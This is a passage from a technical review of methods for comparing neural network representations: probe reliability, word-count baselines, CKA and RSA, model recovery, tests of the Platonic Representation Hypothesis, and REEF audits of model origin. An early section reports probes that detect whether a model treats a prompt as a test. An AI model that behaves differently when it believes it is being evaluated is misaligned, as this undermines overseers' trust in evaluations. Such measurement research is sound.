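V_model is the variance between models. V_framing and V_item measure how much the differences between models change with the framing and the test items, V_rest is the remaining variation, and k and m are the numbers of framings and item samples. In the Qwen2.5 data, differences between models accounted for 0.8 per cent of the variance in the score. With one framing and one sample of items, reliability was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, because V_framing would remain. Unlimited framings, with the study's own items, would raise it to 0.54. The exact figures do not carry over to other models. For example, reliability reached 0.26 in one of the other two families.

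Unstated details of the pipeline also mattered. Noël wrote 12 versions that all fit a published description but differed in details such as which layers to search and whether to drop certain tokens before averaging. The choice of version accounted for 27.5 per cent of the variance, more than any other single component.

### Is the probe reading more than the words?

A classifier that saw only word counts separated the two classes of Noël's test items with an AUC of 0.993, because one class consists of multiple-choice questions and the other of real user requests. To find out how well a direction without content would score, Noël adapted the control task to probes that are not trained on the scored items. The adapted task randomly swaps the two prompts within each of the pairs that define a direction. Directions built this way reached 70 to 116 per cent of the scores in one of the two published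 studies. The other study's main claim is that the score rises with model size. Noël could correct this result only for the search over layers, and the claim still held, with the correlation falling from 0.600 to 0.561.

Heidari and colleagues found an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer of each of the six models they tested, and report that random directions did not separate the prompts this way. Their test prompts came from a benchmark and from logs of real conversations, which also differ in style, and the comparison with random directions does not rule out that the probe detects style. The results also depended on the readout. In a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model, the last token separated the two kinds of prompt in the earliest layers but hardly at all later, while an average over tokens separated them in the middle layers as well.

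A text-only classifier is a more demanding baseline. On XSTest, Tsatsos's probes outperformed one by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC. On a second set of prompts, the margin ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the harmless requests that sounded harmful, so they were partly detecting the appearance of harm.

Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, compared probes with the models' own yes-or-no answers about whether a sentence from a company report or news article concerns environmental, social or governance matters. These are the accuracies for governance:

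| Model | Model's own answer | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.756 | 0.861 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.820 | 0.860 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.842 | 0.859 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 0.800 | 0.863 |

The four models' answers differ by up to 9 points, but their probe accuracies differ by at most 0.4 points. Changing the pooling rule for Llama moved its probe accuracy by the same amount, so probe accuracy doesn't distinguish the models. A classifier using only word counts scored 0.856, so the probes may score alike mainly because most labels can be predicted from the words alone. The probes had a clearer lead over word counts on environmental sentences, where the best probe scored 0.951 and the word-count classifier scored 0.883.

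### Probes in a new context

Testing a probe on data from a new source can expose such shortcuts. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes on seven models to predict language learners' proficiency from their essays, using nine essay collections in seven languages. Agreement with human ratings, measured by weighted kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), averaged 0.587 when the training and test essays came from the same mixture of collections, and 0.379 when the test essays came from a collection left out of training. The probes' lead over a baseline that used only essay, sentence and word length shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. On the held-out collections, the best model also changed irregularly from layer to layer, so the results do not establish which model represents proficiency best.

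Part of the fall may come from the scoring. The collections differ in their typical level, so a probe scores higher on a mixed test if it can recognise the collection. Testing within one collection removes that advantage. The range of levels is also often narrower, which tends to lower kappa even if the errors stay the same size. The length baseline fell too, from about 0.45 to 0.34.

A probe can fail to transfer to a new context even when the information it was trained to detect is still present. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), probes for information about a disturbance injected into a network scored 20.6 to 28.9 per cent on fresh text with numbered sentences, and 11.1 to 12.2 per cent on the same text without the numbers. Deleting the numbers also shifted the position of every later token, so the information may have remained but no longer matched the probes'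 original decision boundaries. Training a new probe in the new context would test this. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) similarly reports that activation probes perform poorly when conversations become long or run over several turns.

Successful transfer is more informative, provided the old and new data do not share a shortcut. Li and Kim's grammaticality probes worked on many kinds of error they had not been trained on, and to some extent in other languages.

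### Similarity measures as averages over probes

Probes and similarity measures are closer relatives than they look. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, proved that several standard measures equal the average agreement between linear readouts of two networks. Let z be a list of target values, one for each of n inputs, and let X be a centred representation matrix with covariance C = XᵀX/n. The best readout weights under their criterion are

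w = (1/n) G⁻¹ Xᵀz, with G = aC + bI

Here a penalises strong outputs and b penalises large weights. The weights v for the second network, Y, have the same form. The analyst measures the agreement between the two readouts as the inner product of Xw and Yv, and averages it over random targets with uncorrelated values of equal variance.

With a = 0, the normalised average is linear CKA. With a = 1 and b = 0, it is the average squared correlation from CCA. When both terms are present, w is a ridge probe, and the average squared distance between the readouts is a measure called GULP. Choosing between CKA and CCA therefore means choosing how strongly to regularise the probes, with CKA at the extreme where only the penalty on weights matters.

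For targets of +1 and −1, Xᵀz points from the average of one class to the average of the other. This is the difference-of-averages probe of Noël, Heidari and colleagues, and Li and Kim. CKA measures how well such probes on two networks would agree if somebody labelled the inputs by tossing a coin.

Few auditors care about random labels, and two representations can have a high average over such labels while disagreeing completely about one property, especially one that accounts for little of the variance. Harvey and colleagues also give the best and worst cases over all targets, which are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of (K_X K_Y + K_Y K_X)/2, with K_X = XG⁻¹Xᵀ/n and K_Y defined likewise. An analyst interested in a particular property can use its labels as z instead of averaging.

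A close Procrustes fit between suitably normalised representations provably guarantees a small average distance between readouts. The reverse holds only when the two networks differ along few dimensions. A small distance does not always mean that the readouts are similar, because readouts from high-dimensional representations are themselves small. For example, if two networks' activity patterns have nothing in common, and each is spread evenly over 25 dimensions and scaled to a total variance of 1, the average squared distance between their readouts is only 0.08, because each readout has an average squared size of only 0.04. The theory also concerns linear regression on a fixed set of inputs, so it does not predict how well a probe will do on new text.

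### Can the analysis find the right model?

If flexible readouts hide differences between models, they should also make it harder to tell which model produced some data. Researchers test this with model recovery, in which they generate data from a known model and check whether the analysis picks that model out of a set of candidates.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, used 20 image networks and a task in which people choose the odd one out of three pictures. They fitted a linear map to each network to predict millions of human choices, then simulated choices from one fitted network at a time. They next fitted a new linear map to each of the 20 networks using the simulated choices, and checked which network best predicted simulated choices on new images. Guessing would identify the network that generated the choices 5 per cent of the time. The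 comparison identified it less than 20 per cent of the time with a few thousand simulated choices for training, less than half the time with 100,000, and less than 80 per cent of the time with 4.2 million.

The errors were systematic, with one network, a version of CLIP, often identified as the best match for data that other networks had generated. Giving every network the same number of features did not help. The generating network was hardest to identify when the fitted map had changed its geometry most, and when its effective dimension was high after fitting. Less flexible maps made the networks easier to tell apart but predicted human choices less well, so an analyst who picks the method that predicts best tends to pick the one that identifies models worst.

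Fixed RSA, which fits no weights, does not solve the problem in every case. *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulated responses from one set of features and tested whether regression or RSA scored that set higher than a rival with some features replaced. The RSA column uses correlation distance and Pearson's correlation, with 200 inputs and five features replaced.

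| How the responses arose | Regression | RSA |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of 10 of the 20 features | 94.2% | 91.6% |
| The same, with 40 irrelevant features added | 90.0% | 98.5% |
| The same 20 features, with the irrelevant ones strongly correlated | 93.8% | 76.1% |
| From distances between inputs, linear readout | 97.1% | 99.0% |
| From distances between inputs, S-shaped readout | 95.9% | 99.0% |

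Regression can learn to ignore irrelevant features, but it needs data to estimate their weights. RSA estimates no weights, but every feature contributes to its distances, so a block of correlated irrelevant features can dominate them. The gain in the second row probably comes from correlation distance, which subtracts each input's average over its features. This also removes some of the signal, because the response here is the sum of ten features. With 20 features it removes half of the squared length of the signal's direction, and with 60 only a sixth. RSA with straight-line distance did much worse in the last two rows, at 85.4 and 83.4 per cent.

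In a simulation of brain scans, learning feature weights improved the fit of both the right model and its rival but did not improve the choice between them. With 200 inputs and low noise, it raised the right model's correlation with the data from 0.367 to 0.616 and the rival's from 0.333 to 0.585, so the gap between them narrowed from 0.034 to 0.031. With more noise, learning the weights led to the right choice 72.2 per cent of the time, compared with 75.0 per cent for fixed RSA.

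In both studies, the true model was among the candidates. An analyst with real data cannot be sure of this, and a comparison will rank one candidate first even if all of them are wrong.

### A property the model may not use

A probe trained to predict a property may be detecting something else that goes along with the labels, so it is not necessarily safer evidence than a similarity score. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) probed Llama 3 models for rhetorical parallels, such as two lines of a sermon with the same construction. On a ranking measure that runs from 0 to 1, the probes scored 0.93, while the same family of models scored 0.17 to 0.18 when asked directly. A baseline that used only the distance between the lines in the text scored 0.98, so the probes' higher score may not show that the models had knowledge they failed to express. The probe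 and the prompted model were also not doing quite the same task, because the researchers had shuffled the candidate lines in the prompts to remove the distance cue.

Even a probe that detects the right property shows only that the information is present, and the model's later layers may ignore it. Heidari and colleagues compared their probe's score for each prompt with how much the model's output mentioned being tested. The correlation stayed below 0.19 at every layer of every model, and in four of the six models the probe's highest correlation was lower than that of random directions. Few outputs mentioned testing, which limits how high the correlation could be.

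In the models where the researchers added the probe's direction to the activations, mentions of testing rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. This shows that the direction can influence the output, but not that the models rely on it without intervention. By contrast, in Agarwal's results, probes detected many concepts well, but adding the corresponding directions barely increased those concepts in the generated text.

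Amnesic probing comes closer to testing whether a model uses a property. Researchers remove the property from the activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes. If it changes more than when they remove an equally large but arbitrary part of the activations, the model probably depended on that information. If nothing changes, the model may not have used the property, or the activations may contain a second copy that the probe did not find.

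## Nearest neighbours and the claim that models converge

Researchers have tested especially often the claim that neural networks' representations become more alike as the networks become more capable, even when some networks were trained only on text and others only on images. Many of these tests used the same models and the same 1,024 captioned pictures. The results differ, largely because researchers made different choices about how many neighbours to count, how many inputs to draw them from, how to weight near and far pairs, and how to correct for chance.

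### The hypothesis and its original test

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data and for different tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave. In this analogy, pictures and captions are like shadows of one world, and a good enough model of either would recover that world.

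Their theoretical argument concerns an idealised world made of events, each with exactly one picture and one caption. A contrastive network learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from observations paired at random. At its optimum, the inner product of the vectors for observations a and b is

log( P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ) + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur together. Pictures and captions match events one to one, so these probabilities are the same for both. A picture network and a text network therefore end up with the same table of inner products, apart from the constant, and their linear CKA is 1. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not cover captions that leave out part of the picture.

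"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" tested this claim on 1,024 pictures and their captions from Wikipedia. It represented each picture by a vision model's summary vector and each caption by the average of a language model's token vectors. It clipped the largest values, scaled the vectors to length 1, computed mutual k-NN with k = 10 for every pair of layers, and reported the highest score. Language models that were better at predicting web text matched the vision models more closely.

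Huh and colleagues' evidence for convergence already depended on their analysis choices. CKA showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind, and the trend became clearer as they restricted the comparison to fewer nearest neighbours. They argued that CKA is too strict because it also compares how models relate unconnected things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. They also found no strong signal in the last token's vector unless they put the caption in a prompt.

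The highest score was only 0.16, which means that a picture and its caption shared on average 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong alignment with some noise or weak alignment with most of the difference unexplained.

### The Aristotelian version

Gröger and colleagues repeated the test with 12 language models and 17 vision models, which make 204 pairs. They calibrated each pair's highest score across layers against shuffled pairings, and correlated the scores with the language models' capability.

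| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual k-NN | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKA over shared neighbours only | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that the apparent convergence in overall geometry came mostly from larger models being wider and deeper, but that the convergence in neighbourhoods is real. A version of CKA that depends on the distances between nearby inputs showed no alignment after calibration. The models' representations increasingly matched in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues call this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one. They found the same pattern when they compared language models with video models.

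The calibrated CKA correlation is still positive, at 0.45, but the 204 pairs contain only 12 different language models. If the sample size is taken as 12, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.17 to 0.81, so the result is compatible with both no trend and a strong one.

### A larger gallery

Mutual k-NN scores depend on the gallery, the set of items in which an analyst looks for neighbours. In a gallery of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be another vehicle, because the gallery has nothing closer. With millions of pictures, the nearest neighbour might be a car photographed from the same angle in a vision model, and a caption about the same make of car in a language model. Mutual k-NN counts this as a disagreement, even though both neighbours are sensible.

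In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the original 1,024 items as queries and searched for their neighbours in galleries of up to 15 million items. These are the scores for the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA 3B. The chance levels are k/n.

| Gallery | k | Mutual k-NN | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.135 | 0.01 |
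| 15 million | 1 | 0.001 | 0.00000007 |
| 15 million | 10 | 0.008 | 0.0000007 |

The tendency of better language models to match the vision model more closely also weakened, and it disappeared with ten neighbours in a gallery of a million. Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two language models or two vision models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger galleries, so a larger gallery does not lower every score to near zero.

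When Koepke and colleagues kept k at one hundredth of the gallery's size as the gallery grew, the cross-modal scores stayed stable and the capability trend returned. The original test used about the same proportion, with ten neighbours out of 1,024. Koepke and colleagues therefore argue that the "local" neighbourhoods in the two earlier studies were broad categories, and that the models share only coarse structure.

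Coarse agreement would produce this pattern. Suppose, for example, that two models sort a gallery into the same 100 equally large topics but order the items within each topic independently. If k is one hundredth of the gallery, each neighbourhood is the whole topic and the score is close to 1 whatever the gallery's size. If k is fixed at 10, the score is about 10 divided by the number of items in a topic, which is 0.10 for a gallery of 10,000 items and 0.001 for a gallery of a million.

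The real scores fell more slowly than this. From the smallest to the largest gallery in the table, the number of items rose about 15,000-fold, while the score for k = 10 fell 17-fold. In the largest gallery, the score was about 12,000 times the chance level (the paper gives about 800, which matches a gallery of one million). This suggests that the models also agree on some distinctions finer than topics. But Koepke and colleagues report that most of the matches in their examples from the large galleries were near-duplicates that their filter had missed, such as two crops of one photograph. They also point out that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so a 1 per cent overlap is far from convergence, even if it would be very unlikely by chance.

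Shi and colleagues measured the same effect on photographs from a different source, using galleries of 256 to 16,384 items. For vision–language pairs, the median score with k = 10 fell 11-fold, from 0.091 to 0.0085, as the gallery grew 64-fold. For pairs of vision models, the rate they report implies that the score fell by a little more than half. Scores for language models that differed only in their random seed barely changed. When the neighbourhood was the same share of the gallery, the median scores for k = 10 and k = 100 were within 4 per cent of each other, but those for k = 1 differed by up to 19 per cent.

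They attribute the collapse at least partly to the change of scale, since a fixed k covers shorter distances in a larger gallery. This explanation is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' evidence. The gallery's size determines how fine a distinction the score tests, while agreement at that level depends on the two models. Analysts comparing scores from galleries of different sizes should therefore keep k/n constant and use a k greater than 1.

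### Near and far pairs of sentences

Wu and Khosla asked a related question about 16 language models, with text from the web as input. Instead of switching from one measure to another, they modified RSA so that it could give more weight to nearby sentences. Their neighbourhood-weighted version of its rank correlation is

Σ w (u − ū)(v − v̄) / √( Σ w (u − ū)² × Σ w (v − v̄)² )

Here u and v are the ranks of a pair's distance in the two models, w is the pair's weight, and ū and v̄ are their weighted averages. In the simplest version, w is 1 if either sentence is among the other's k nearest neighbours in at least one of the models, and 0 otherwise. The ranks always come from the full set of pairs. When k is large enough to include all the other sentences, every weight is 1 and the result is ordinary RSA.

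The average score was about 0.10 when each neighbourhood contained 0.5 per cent of the sentences, 0.31 at 20 per cent, and 0.53 when all pairs were included. A second version, with weights that fall gradually with distance, gave the same pattern. Wu and Khosla conclude that the broad arrangement of sentences is very similar across language models, but the details are much less similar.

They also show that the score need not rise with the size of the neighbourhood. In a made-up example with 20 points in five groups, when they moved the groups around but kept the arrangement within each group, the local score was 1.00 and the overall score was 0.14. When they kept the groups in place and shuffled the points within each one, the local score was −0.16 and the overall score was 0.93.

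The negative score points to a problem with comparing 0.10 and 0.53 directly, which is that the two have different chance levels. Suppose two models are unrelated and the neighbourhoods are very small. Half of the selected pairs are then close together in the first model and at a random distance in the second, and the other half are the reverse. If ranks run from 0 to 1, each model's rank is close to 0 for half of the pairs and spread evenly from 0 to 1 for the rest. The average rank is 1/4, the variance is 1/6 − 1/16 = 5/48 and the covariance is −1/16. The correlation is therefore

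(−1/16) / (5/48) = −0.6

The chance level for ordinary RSA is 0. If the local chance level were −0.6, rescaling the local score as in calibration would give (0.10 + 0.6)/(1 + 0.6) = 0.44, which is not far below 0.53.

Even related models can get a negative local score. If two models' distances have a joint normal distribution and an overall rank correlation of 0.53, the pairs among the closest 0.5 per cent in either model have a correlation of about −0.25. The models in this example agree equally well at every distance, so the negative score comes only from how the pairs were selected.

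These calculations assume that the selected pairs have the smallest distances overall. In real text, some sentences are far from all others, so even their nearest neighbours rank high in distance, which moves the chance level towards zero. Wu and Khosla would need to shuffle their own data to find the actual level. Until then, the drop from 0.53 to 0.10 is weak evidence that language models disagree more about nearby sentences than about distant ones.

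### Why the two results do not conflict

Gröger and colleagues asked whether similarity between language and vision models rises with capability, and found that it does for local structure but not for global structure. Wu and Khosla asked how similar pairs of language models are at different distances, and found more similarity in global structure than in local structure. These findings seem opposed but can both be true, because a low score can rise with capability while a high one stays flat. For example, if neighbour overlap rises from 0.08 to 0.16 across a family of models and overall similarity stays at 0.50, only the neighbour overlap shows convergence, although overall similarity is higher throughout.

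Wu and Khosla make this point themselves. They did not test for a trend, so their result does not imply that global similarity increases more with capability.

The two studies also define local agreement differently. Mutual k-NN measures whether two models have the same nearest neighbours, while neighbourhood-weighted RSA measures how similarly they rank the distances among the selected pairs. Two models could have the same ten neighbours for every sentence and still order them differently. This helps explain how Herbst and colleagues could find that Qwen3-8B and the text-embedding model NV-Embed-v2 share about half of their nearest neighbours, when Wu and Khosla's typical local score is only 0.10.

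### Which neighbours, how far, and how the whole set connects

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the Aristotelian version rests on an uneven comparison. Mutual k-NN is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. If the two measures show different trends, either difference could be the reason. The paper therefore tests the same 204 pairs of models with all four combinations of these properties.

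For a global measure that ignores distances, they used the minimum spanning tree. This is the set of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. To add distances to either measure, they gave every shared link a weight of

exp( −|log(distance in X / distance in Y)| / τ )

after putting both models' distances on a common scale. A smaller τ makes the test stricter. With τ = 0.1, a link that is 10 per cent longer in one model than in the other gets a weight of 0.39, and with τ = 0.01 it gets practically none.

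| Setting | Neighbour score kept | Tree score kept |
|---|---|---|
| Distances ignored | 100% | 100% |
| τ = 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| τ = 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| τ = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Both scores rose with model size when distances were ignored. Both trends weakened at about the same rate as the distance requirement became stricter. You et al. conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, locally and globally, but much less on how far apart they are.

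The falling percentages alone are not evidence for this, because a stricter test lowers any imperfect score. At τ = 0.01, even a difference of 1 per cent removes most of a link's weight. The weaker trends are more informative, but with only about a twentieth of the score left, noise could also hide part of a trend.

The conclusion about global structure has a more serious weakness, because the tree score is mostly mutual k-NN with k = 1. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour if no two distances are equal. If the link were missing, adding it would create a loop, and removing the input's other link in that loop would make the tree shorter. Shi and colleagues found that these links make up about 85 per cent of each tree and about 88 per cent of the links that vision and language models share. The tree score's dependence on nearest neighbours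 probably explains why You and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.97 between their local and global scores.

The remaining links connect clusters of neighbours to one another, so they are a better test of global structure. Shi and colleagues found that at least 93 per cent of model pairs shared more of these links than expected by chance. But they did not establish that this agreement grows with model size. In the one family for which they report the test, the trend was 0.57 with a p-value of 0.23.

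### Calibrating one layer instead of the best layer

The decline in the CKA trend after calibration may come from calibrating the best layer score, whose threshold depends on the highest chance level of any layer pair. Shi and colleagues tested how calibrating this score affects trends with model size in four language model families. The table gives the rank correlation between model size and the best CKA score, averaged over vision models.

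| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend disappeared or reversed in the families where the highest chance level rose at least as fast as the raw score. In Pythia, the raw score rose about four times as fast as the threshold, and the trend remained. Calibration changed the trends of mutual k-NN and debiased CKA by at most 0.06 in every family. When Shi and colleagues calibrated ordinary CKA at the middle or last layer instead of the best one, its trend kept its sign in all four families.

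They conclude that global convergence remains an open question, which is fair but doesn't restore the original claim. They tested only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, so no trend in those families could reach a p-value below 1/6. Larger models in these families are also deeper and wider, which makes it hard to separate the effects of size, depth and width.

In the same study, the trend in mutual k-NN depended on whether the vectors were clipped. Huh and colleagues clipped the largest values in each vector before scaling it to length 1. After the chance level was subtracted, the trend at the middle layer of BLOOMZ was 0.84 for mutual k-NN and 0.70 for CKA with clipping, and −0.92 and −1.00 without it. Clipping may well be sensible, since it limits dominant dimensions, but a paper that reports k, the gallery and the calibration but not the clipping omits a step that can reverse its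 result.

### Does similarity follow competence?

The Platonic hypothesis predicts that stronger language models will match vision models more closely. Koepke and colleagues checked this with 55 language models on the original 1,024 captions. They fitted a line to the models from the 2024 study and used it to predict the scores of stronger ones. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the line predicted the new scores less accurately than their own average would have, and the match with vision had levelled off.

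The prediction held up better when they measured capability by text prediction or by HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. The line then explained 49 per cent of the variation among the new models for text prediction and 30 per cent for HellaSwag. They also kept the vision model fixed, which can limit how high the score goes. They saw the same levelling off with four sizes of DINOv2, but didn't test language and vision models that improve together.

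In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) measured similarity between language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. Fourteen models were more similar on the problems that most of them failed (CKA 0.897) than on those that most of them solved (0.830). Mutual k-NN with k = 5 showed the same pattern (0.645 and 0.584). If models become alike by representing the world correctly, they should be more similar on the problems that most of them solved.

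The evidence is weaker than it looks. The difference was clear for science and misconceptions, but it was only 0.007 for common sense and reversed for mathematics (0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones). Hard and easy problems are also different inputs, which can change similarity for reasons unrelated to whether the answers are right. In Usama and Chang's control with random weights, pairs of untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for pairs of trained models, so high CKA on these problems is not evidence that models have learned the same things. They used ordinary CKA with about 200 problems per group, so part of both scores may come from the models' width.

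### The best case for convergence

Defenders of the convergence claim can reply that the original captions had too little detail to measure how much the models have in common. Wikipedia captions often name a person or place without describing the picture. No language model could match a vision model on details that the caption omits, so a low score on such data is weak evidence about how similar the models are.

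Herbst and colleagues provide the strongest support for this reply. Across recent language models, they found a correlation of 0.66 between a model's knowledge and how closely it matched vision models on detailed captions, and this did not change after calibration. For scores on ARC, a test of school science, the correlation was 0.73. Mathematical ability was not significantly related to the match, which they explain by its weaker connection to what pictures show.

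Comparing the scores with those of other models helps show how high they are, which a chance level cannot do. On detailed captions, separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3. CLIP and SigLIP 2, which were trained specifically to match pictures with text, scored lower, although a newer image-text model scored higher. Two models of the same kind reached only about 0.5 out of 1, so a score of 0.3 is not as low as the maximum of 1 would suggest.

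Defenders of convergence also have a theoretical argument. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that separately trained image and text models can learn the same representation up to a rotation. The proof assumes that the images and texts depict the same world and that the training pairs in both link the same states of that world. Language models learn by predicting the next token rather than from such pairs, which may explain why they only partly match vision models. In the paper's experiments, a text model with 109 million parameters matched vision models better than language models 660 times its size did. If next-token training is the cause, the levelling off found by Koepke and colleagues could be a limit of how developers train language models, not of convergence in general.

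These replies do not answer the objection about scale. Herbst and colleagues used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, the same proportion as in the original test, so their results cannot show whether the models agree on finer distinctions.

Koepke and colleagues tested the effect of better captions more directly, using machine-written descriptions of up to 500 words for ImageNet pictures. Longer captions made language models more similar to vision models, but the gain levelled off at 100 to 250 words. The similarity then reached 83 to 92 per cent of that between two vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51 to 58 per cent when measured by RSA. They conclude that vision and language models share coarse structure but differ in how the details are organised.

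Their own figures complicate this conclusion. When they computed RSA among pictures of a single class, the match was 77 to 85 per cent of that between vision models. For class averages, it was 0.79, which is 84 per cent of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. By this standard, the models agree about as well within classes as between them, so the low overall figure must have another source. Nearly all pairs in the full comparison are of pictures from different classes, so the models may disagree mainly about how individual pictures relate to other classes, which averaging each class would hide.

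### What survives the changes of method

Vision and language models share far more nearest neighbours than expected by chance, under every change of k, gallery and calibration described above. This is the least surprising result, since captions describe their pictures. Two models of the same kind share more neighbours than a vision model and a language model do, in both small and large galleries.

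Neighbour overlap still rises with capability after calibration, and it does so when each neighbourhood covers about one hundredth of the gallery, but not when it contains ten items out of a million. The rise also depends on the captions, on how researchers measure capability and, in at least one family, on clipping. A careful summary is that more capable language models have tended to match vision models more closely in how they sort items into broad groups.

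The evidence does not settle whether overall geometry converges. The trend in CKA largely disappears when researchers calibrate the best-layer score, but it keeps the same direction at fixed layers and with debiased CKA. In a clearer test, researchers would choose the layers in advance, use debiased CKA, and vary the models' size and width separately.

None of the experiments shows that models are converging on the same representation. Models that did so would agree on distances and on close neighbours in large galleries, but vision and language models agree only weakly on both. It is unclear whether agreement between language models is also weaker among close neighbours, because nobody has measured the chance level of the neighbourhood-weighted score.

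## Audits that use similarity as evidence of a model's origin

If separately trained models become more alike as they improve, a high similarity score becomes weaker evidence that one model was derived from another. Several methods for tracing a model's origin depend on such scores. In a recent test, REEF, the best known of these methods, did not classify any pair of unrelated models as unrelated.

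### The audit question and REEF's answer

Many developers publish a model's weights under a licence that limits what others may do with them. Some other developers have presented a fine-tuned or repackaged copy of such a model as their own. The owner or a third-party reviewer wants to know whether the developer of a suspect model started from the owner's weights or trained from scratch.

Comparing weights can fail to show that one model was derived from another. CodeLlama-7b was made by training Llama-2-7b on another 500 billion tokens, but in tests by Tang and colleagues one weight-based measure gave the two a similarity of only 0.02. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares representations. The auditor runs both models on the same 200 samples from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and computes linear CKA between the models' last-token vectors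 at layer 18. CodeLlama-7b and Llama-2-7b score 0.995 by this method.

Models derived from Llama-2-7b had an average similarity to it of 0.997 at layer 18, compared with 0.222 for unrelated models. Zhang and colleagues colour-coded their results as above 0.8, 0.5 to 0.8, or below 0.5. Later studies classify a model as "unrelated" if it scores below 0.5.

The gap in similarity scores between derived and unrelated models depended on the inputs. It was about 0.8 on TruthfulQA and 0.5 on ToxiGen, a set of statements about demographic groups. Zhang and colleagues recommend TruthfulQA because it gave the largest gap, but they measured that gap on the models they were testing, so it may be smaller for other models.

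One of Zhang and colleagues' results is hard to reconcile with the 0.5 threshold. FuseLLM-7b, which combines Llama-2-7b with MPT-7b and one other model, scored 0.9996 with Llama-2-7b and 0.62 with MPT-7b, and they count both as correct identifications. But CKA is the cosine of the angle between two tables of inner products, and such angles satisfy the triangle inequality. The two scores correspond to angles of 1.6 and 51.7 degrees, so Llama-2-7b and MPT-7b must be between 50.1 and 53.3 degrees apart. Their CKA with each other is therefore between 0.60 and 0.64, which is also above the threshold.

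If all three comparisons used the same inputs and layer, Llama-2-7b is about as similar to MPT-7b as FuseLLM-7b is, although neither Llama-2-7b nor MPT-7b descends from the other. In that case, the score of 0.62 is not evidence that MPT-7b contributed anything to FuseLLM-7b.

### Unrelated models above the line

Tang and colleagues tested the 0.5 threshold on seven pretrained models from five developers, none derived from another, using debiased CKA on 200 TruthfulQA questions. All 21 pairs scored above the threshold, ranging from 0.61 to 0.80 and averaging 0.69. Llama-3.1-8b and Mistral-7b, from different companies, scored 0.77. The copies with random weights mentioned earlier averaged 0.46, so training raised the similarity.

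They then added each base model's Instruct version, which its developer had fine-tuned to follow instructions, and ran REEF on all 14 models. A base model and its Instruct version count as related, and all other pairs count as unrelated.

| Pairs | Ordinary CKA, average | Debiased CKA, average |
|---|---|---|
| 7 related | 0.843 | 0.801 |
| 84 unrelated | 0.718 | 0.646 |

The two groups overlapped with either version of CKA. With debiased CKA, the base version of Qwen3-1.7b scored 0.685 with the base version of Qwen2.5-7b, but only 0.674 with its own Instruct version, so no threshold can classify both pairs correctly. An auditor who runs the test once would not know that another 200 questions might reverse this small difference.

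In a larger test with 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs, REEF scored every pair above 0.5, so it correctly flagged all the related pairs but also wrongly flagged all the unrelated ones.

Other studies that used REEF as a baseline got very different scores for unrelated models. *FNF* (2026) compared Llama-2-7b-chat with two models with the same architecture, trained from scratch on other data. *SELF* (2025) compared Llama-2-7b with seven unrelated models on five sets of inputs, and the scores varied widely between sets.

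| Study | Reference | Unrelated models | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-2-7b | Several, including Mistral-7b | 0.22 on average |
| *FNF* | Llama-2-7b-chat | Two of the same architecture | 0.37 and 0.42 |
| *SELF* | Llama-2-7b | Seven, on five sets of inputs | 0.68 at most |
| Tang and colleagues | 14 models | 672 pairs | 0.73 on average |

The 0.5 threshold works in the first two rows and fails in the last two. In *FNF*, four fine-tuned variants of Llama-2 had similarity scores between 0.74 and 0.998 with Llama-2-7b-chat, well above the scores of the two models trained from scratch. An auditor who saw only this study would have good reason to trust the threshold.

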